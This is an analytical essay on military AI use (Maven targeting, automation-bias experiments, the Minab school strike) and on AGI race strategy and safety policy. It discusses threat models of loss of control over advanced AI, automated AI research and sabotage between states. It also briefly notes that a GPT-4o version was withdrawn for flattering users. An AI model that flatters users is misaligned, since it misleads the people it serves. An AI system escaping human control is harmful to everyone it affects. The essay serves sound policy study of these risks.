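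Goldfarb and Lindsay also recognize an important exception. If a commander can state in advance exactly when to take an action, machines can carry it out in any number of cases, and the organization has reason to concentrate decisions at the top. This arrangement would make a government least dependent on its soldiers. AI may have widened the exception since 2020, when they described recent progress in AI as better prediction. A commander can now write down priorities in ordinary language, and a language model can apply them to cases nobody listed, though it may not apply them well.

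#### What later work suggests

A judgment can become more important while fewer people make it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that an American army unit using the Maven targeting system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The unit needed 20 people, while the older cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Each of the 20 matters more, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would predict, but far fewer people might notice something wrong or object, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

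In March 2026, soon after the war on Iran began, Lindsay argued in The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* that the American military could use AI in the war only because of decades of investment and skilled personnel. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly said on a Lawfare podcast that AI targeting will spread slowly and unevenly because it depends on surveillance, data systems and weapons that take decades and billions of dollars to build. Both arguments give good reason to expect that few countries will soon match the United States. They show that an armed force needs capable people to build and run such a system, but not that those people think hard about each target.

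Branka Marijan doubts that theories of technology diffusion and military adoption answer worries about AGI and loss of control. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, she warns that as AI shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it, human judgment may become a procedure instead of real reflection. Maven helped strike 1,000 targets on the war's first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once and some of the planning came earlier, so we cannot tell from the average how long anyone spent on a given target.

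### What people do with a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's advice. The participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by a few features, and practised on five examples. They then judged ten more, with part of each aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to decide.

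After most of their answers, participants received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn varied at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they told participants that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still in training.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it more sensibly.

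The differences are small, and few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. Changing an answer is also not necessarily bias, because participants were right only about 53 percent of the time in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and anyone that unsure has good reason to take advice.

The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring bias. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original sample who had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9 percent. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the study estimated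 that cadets followed the AI about 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, and the others about 18 percent.

Most people kept their own answer when the AI was wrong, and future officers did so more often than civilians. This is encouraging evidence that people can stay in charge, and it fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that armed forces will need to develop judgment. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have shown that military training caused the difference. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

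The task in the experiment may also have been easier than real life, because the AI was wrong about half the time. Armed forces are more likely to adopt systems that are usually right, and an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen a system get 500 targets right has less reason to check the next one. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a danger the machine fails to report.

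People can also trust an automated system too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's computer system had correctly identified it as civilian. More human control would not have saved the passengers. Kahn and colleagues add that individual bias is only one source of risk, because an armed force could order its staff to trust a system more than they should. Staff who follow that order are doing their job as instructed, so a survey of individuals would not detect the problem.

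### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that the school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which were lawful targets. Most of the dead were children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in March that at least 175 people died.

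Early reports blamed people for the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said the target information was out of date. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but a reviewer who did not compare these images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a strongly partisan newsletter, summarizes the review's findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline goes further than the summary by naming only AI. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

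Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Amnesty International USA quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude". He said that the company's limits on military use had therefore not been broken, whether or not Claude played a part. In June The Next Web reported that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve Claude.

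These statements are more compatible than they sound. Maven could have recommended the site because someone had left an old entry in a database, and a person could then have approved it. The software would have worked as designed, a human would have made the final decision, and the school would still have been hit. Goldfarb and Lindsay's table covers this case, since they expect targeting errors when goals are clear and data is poor.

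Several important facts remain unestablished:

- whether Maven recommended the school, and on what information
- whether Claude had any part in the strike
- what the person who approved it saw, and how long they had to look
- whether anyone would have caught the mistake with more staff or more time

Without them, the Minab case does not show whether AI weakened human judgment. Armed forces made similar mistakes before they had such systems. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps.

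AI could still make such mistakes more common just by speeding up strikes. Suppose one target in 200 is wrong, whether a person or an AI selects it. A force that strikes 50 targets a day hits a wrong one about every four days, and it may find the bad data before the next mistake. At 1,000 strikes a day, it hits about five wrong targets on the first day and has much less time to find the bad data between mistakes.

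The aftermath of the Iran school strike bears on whether people can correct an institution after it fails. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that members of Congress were pressing for the results of the investigation. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit the defence secretary's travel money until he released them. By 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released them.

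## What do the theories imply for an AGI race and for safety policy?

Governments often hand decisions to AI because they fear that a rival will do it first. When Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to build AI into many of their systems, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the remark to show how far the idea of a race with China has shaped American policy. Hegseth's judgement makes sense only if coming second would be very damaging, and Ding's and Horowitz's theories bear directly on how damaging it would be.

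### What is it worth to be first?

Diffusion theory implies that the first country to build AGI gets only a head start in a contest that lasts for decades, and it can waste that head start. Getting there first is probably not worth much extra danger.

An invented example shows how the value of being first affects safety. Suppose a government can skip six months of tests on a new AI system. Skipping them raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, but adds a 2 percent chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of damage, so the expected damage is 20 units. If being first is worth 200 units more than being second, skipping the tests gains 40 units on average, which is more than the expected damage, and the government skips them. If being first is worth only 50 units more, the average gain is 10 units, and the government runs the tests.

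But a smaller prize does not guarantee caution, because an AI disaster could harm many countries and a government may count only the damage at home. If 400 of the 1,000 units of damage fall at home, the government expects a loss of 8 units and skips the tests even for the smaller prize. So even if diffusion theory is right, countries would still need to agree on safety rules.

Rivals may also catch up quickly on the invention itself, which is a separate reason to value a lead less. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, OpenAI revealed little about its methods. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads, such as the one in stealth aircraft, last much longer.

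They also accept that self-improving AI is the best case for a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. But a company that kept such a system for internal use would reveal much less to its competitors than OpenAI did by releasing o1.

### The case that a lead could be decisive

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, important officials in the Biden administration came to believe after ChatGPT appeared that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would let whoever built it first dominate the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most detailed strategic argument from similar premises. It describes superintelligence as more than a new weapon because it could "fast-track all future military innovation".

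In one scenario, an AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. A company runs 10,000 copies, which design the next generation without people. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The leader's advantage might then last "for years—or indefinitely".

The advantage could take two forms. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others in most conflicts, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's power and water systems, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent that retaliation, perhaps by finding every nuclear submarine or shooting down every missile.

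Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless oppose a race. They think a country that automated AI research at full speed would very probably lose control of it, and that governments might accept the risk anyway. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that a more than three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would be too high, but officials who feared defeat by a rival might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control.

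They also expect rivals to intervene. If the United States gathered its best researchers and chips in one desert compound to build superintelligence, China could see the site by satellite and would have reason to sabotage it, whether it feared that the project would succeed or that it would cause an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would threaten each other's most dangerous projects, first with spying and hacking, and with missiles as a last resort.

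Safety that depends on deterrence would be fragile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also favours deterrence over racing, but predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress without halting it permanently. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers, missile strikes might be the only way left to threaten those projects, and a government would have to choose between accepting a rival's project and risking a war.

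Hendrycks and colleagues also concede to Horowitz, whose book they cite, that inventing a weapon does not guarantee an advantage from it. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used tanks more systematically in the Second. Likewise, even if a superintelligence designed a perfect missile defence, the country would still need the factories to build it. This concession weakens the case for a decisive lead in most physical weapons, but it weakens the case for a decisive lead in hacking much less, because hacking needs few factories.

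### Would AGI end nuclear deterrence?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts the first-mover claim for a reason that does not depend on slow adoption. In his chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, the ability of nuclear states to destroy each other's cities whoever is winning on the battlefield.

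North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now that it has them, even the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon concludes that even a country whose economy grew enormously because of AGI could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

To escape this, a country would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or block nearly every one that the rival launched. Suppose a strike had 1,000 steps that all had to work, and each worked 99.9 percent of the time. If the steps were independent, the strike would succeed about 37 percent of the time. Planners could add backups for many steps, but they could never test the complete plan. The rival could also build decoys, move its launchers at random or smuggle small bombs into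 the attacker's cities.

Fearon makes a strong case that no government could be confident of such a strike, but this answers only part of the first-mover claim. His argument does not cover countries without nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital. He also allows that a country might gain a great deal, at least briefly, if it could disable an enemy's military communications while protecting its own. He says he has no "considered views" on AI systems that act with their own agency, so his chapter is not evidence against loss of control.

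Fearon's view of conventional war is close to diffusion theory. He expects delays between an AI's idea for a weapon and the weapon's use, because people have to build factories, settle disputes and train soldiers. The largest military gains may therefore go to the country that best uses AGI to improve its arms industry.

Leaders may not share his confidence. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, points out in the same volume that governments act on what they believe about AGI, so leaders who wrongly expected a rival to neutralize their nuclear weapons might still attack its data centres. Mueller adds that China might not try to stop the United States, and could instead let it develop AGI first, copy the technology and try to put it to better use. Diffusion theory implies the same strategy for a country in second place.

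### Can racing itself cause accidents?

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the RAND and Perry World House volume that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. By 2025, outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to examine a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

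Better testing methods could explain part of that change, but Brundage replies that faulty products were still reaching the public. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much. This is good evidence of haste, though excessive flattery is a much less serious failure than a system that nobody can shut down.

His argument doesn't require the first-mover claim to be true. Companies also race for customers and investors, who may reward a product that is only three months ahead. Even if diffusion theory persuaded every government that being first matters little to national power, companies would still have reasons to hurry.

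Brundage thinks that competition makes four kinds of crisis more likely:

- a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene
- an attack by a state that fears a rival's coming advantage
- a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease or cyberweapon
- loss of control over an advanced AI system

The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed. Faster progress could shorten it, and AGI might then help leaders predict how a crisis would develop. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has a related reason to worry less about a Chinese advance. In an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published, he noted that the only country to use nuclear weapons did so when no other country had them.

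Kreps assumes that governments and companies could follow one another's progress, at least roughly. A race makes that less likely. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence about its faster research because the evidence could have helped other developers. Kreps's argument therefore supports openness better than speed. She also expected AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long time for the uncertainty she fears.

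### Five races instead of one

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND offer a middle position. According to Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the United States is in five races with China:

1. to develop the most advanced AI
2. to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies
3. to use AI throughout the economy
4. to supply the chips, data centres and technical standards that other countries rely on
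5. to cut corners on safety, which is a race both countries should avoid

They judged in 2025 that the United States narrowly led in developing AI but was in a weaker position in the next three races. China was installing more industrial robots, for instance, and Pentagon agencies were slow to buy new systems. Since the best models were becoming easier to obtain, the advantage of being first might "not prove decisive". Kahl went further in a later Foreign Affairs article, *The Myth of the AI Race*, arguing that neither country could achieve true technological dominance.

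Kahl and Mitre still want the United States to protect its lead with export controls and better security. That is sensible if nobody knows whether AGI will spread as electricity did, because it prepares the country for either result. But the faster a government pushes AI into its armed forces and factories, as they advise, the harder it is to stay out of the race to cut corners. They also recommend practising for a loss of control and sharing information with China about accidents, which would help but would not remove the pressure to hurry.

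### Why the theories pull safety policy in two directions

If a country needs decades to make full use of AI, slowing the most advanced research sets it back only slightly. Suppose it would take 20 years to reorganize its economy around AI, and a safety rule delays each model that is much stronger than the last by 90 days. Four such delays add up to about a year, or 5 percent of the 20 years. Companies could keep spreading existing models during the delays, so the rule would probably set the economy back by less than a year.

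The same theories, however, imply that governments should adopt AI faster than their rivals. A minister who accepts Ding's account may agree to slow the laboratories and then order every hospital and power company to use AI agents within two years. Arbel and Tokson warn that competing countries will delegate too much to AI and supervise it too little, citing drones in the Russia-Ukraine war that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit approval.

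In diffusion theory, the advantage comes from wide and effective use, which does not strictly require this haste. A hospital that has to abandon a faulty system has not used it effectively. Training more engineers could improve both adoption and safety, since people who understand a system are better at noticing its mistakes. However, politicians can count new AI systems within a year, while training engineers takes much longer to show results.

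Policies that promote AI adoption can also speed up AI research, which is supposed to matter less than adoption. Horowitz and Kahn give research spending in the CHIPS and Science Act and investment in electricity as examples. A new power station can run a data centre that helps hospitals with their records and also helps train a more advanced model. Other measures, such as teaching public employees to use AI, speed up research much less. A government worried about loss of control could therefore favour teaching people to use AI over building new computing capacity, but it would give up some of the economic benefit.

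### Adoption first or frontier first?

An adoption-first policy puts money and attention into spreading AI. China's AI Plus Initiative is the clearest example, since the government wants AI to be almost part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. In the United States, Hegseth's order to the armed forces takes the same approach, as do the government-wide training and larger Pentagon purchases that Horowitz and Kahn propose.

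A frontier-first policy begins with the few companies that build the most advanced AI and may slow them down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wanted a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

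Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

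None of these proposals is law. Stanton thinks the prospects could improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). But Terry reports that Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Londono notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, and hopes this will lead to lighter rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

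Which policy is better depends on whether diffusion theory holds for AGI and on how large the risk of losing control is.

| | Loss-of-control risk is large | Loss-of-control risk is small |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion theory is right about AGI | Adoption first: the country gains power, but the danger inside AI companies remains and the danger outside them may grow. Frontier first: the country becomes safer and gives up little power. | Adoption first: the country gains power at little risk. Frontier first: the delay costs little and brings little benefit. |
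| Diffusion theory is wrong about AGI | Adoption first: the country may fall behind whoever leads in AGI, and the danger remains. Frontier first: the country becomes safer if its rivals also slow down; if they do not, a less careful rival may build AGI first. | Adoption first: the country falls behind the leader, though its extra chips and power stations help it to catch up. Frontier first: the country gives up a valuable lead for little extra safety. |

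Racing to build AGI is clearly the best policy only if diffusion theory is wrong and the risk of losing control is small. A country gains little by racing if the theory is right. If the theory is wrong and the risk is large, a government might still race because it expects its rival to. Hendrycks and colleagues compare several countries making that choice to a global game of Russian roulette.

The hardest choice is therefore in the lower left of the table, and it depends on whether rivals would slow down too. Kahl and Mitre put China's best models only months behind America's in 2025. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a lead that small. Anthropic argues for widening the lead by 2028, with tighter controls on chips and faster adoption in democracies, partly because a large lead would help it discuss safety with Chinese experts. Anthropic would also profit from weaker competitors.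 A wider lead could make China more afraid of an American monopoly and so more willing to sabotage American projects.

Brundage would instead check whether both sides follow shared safety rules. Few companies make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could estimate how much computing power each country has. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. He also warns that past arms-control agreements took years to negotiate.

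Governments can also combine the two policies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that when automated AI research passes some threshold, the government should give companies incentives to move computing power and staff to spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. If diffusion theory is right, this would protect against laboratory accidents and still strengthen the economy.

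The combination would do less to stop people from handing over too many decisions to AI. Moving computers from research to customers could even speed that up, so the government would also need rules about which decisions people must keep. Companies that sell more AI can also afford to train stronger models later, so the threshold would have to stay in force after their revenue grew, when they would have more to spend on lobbying against it.
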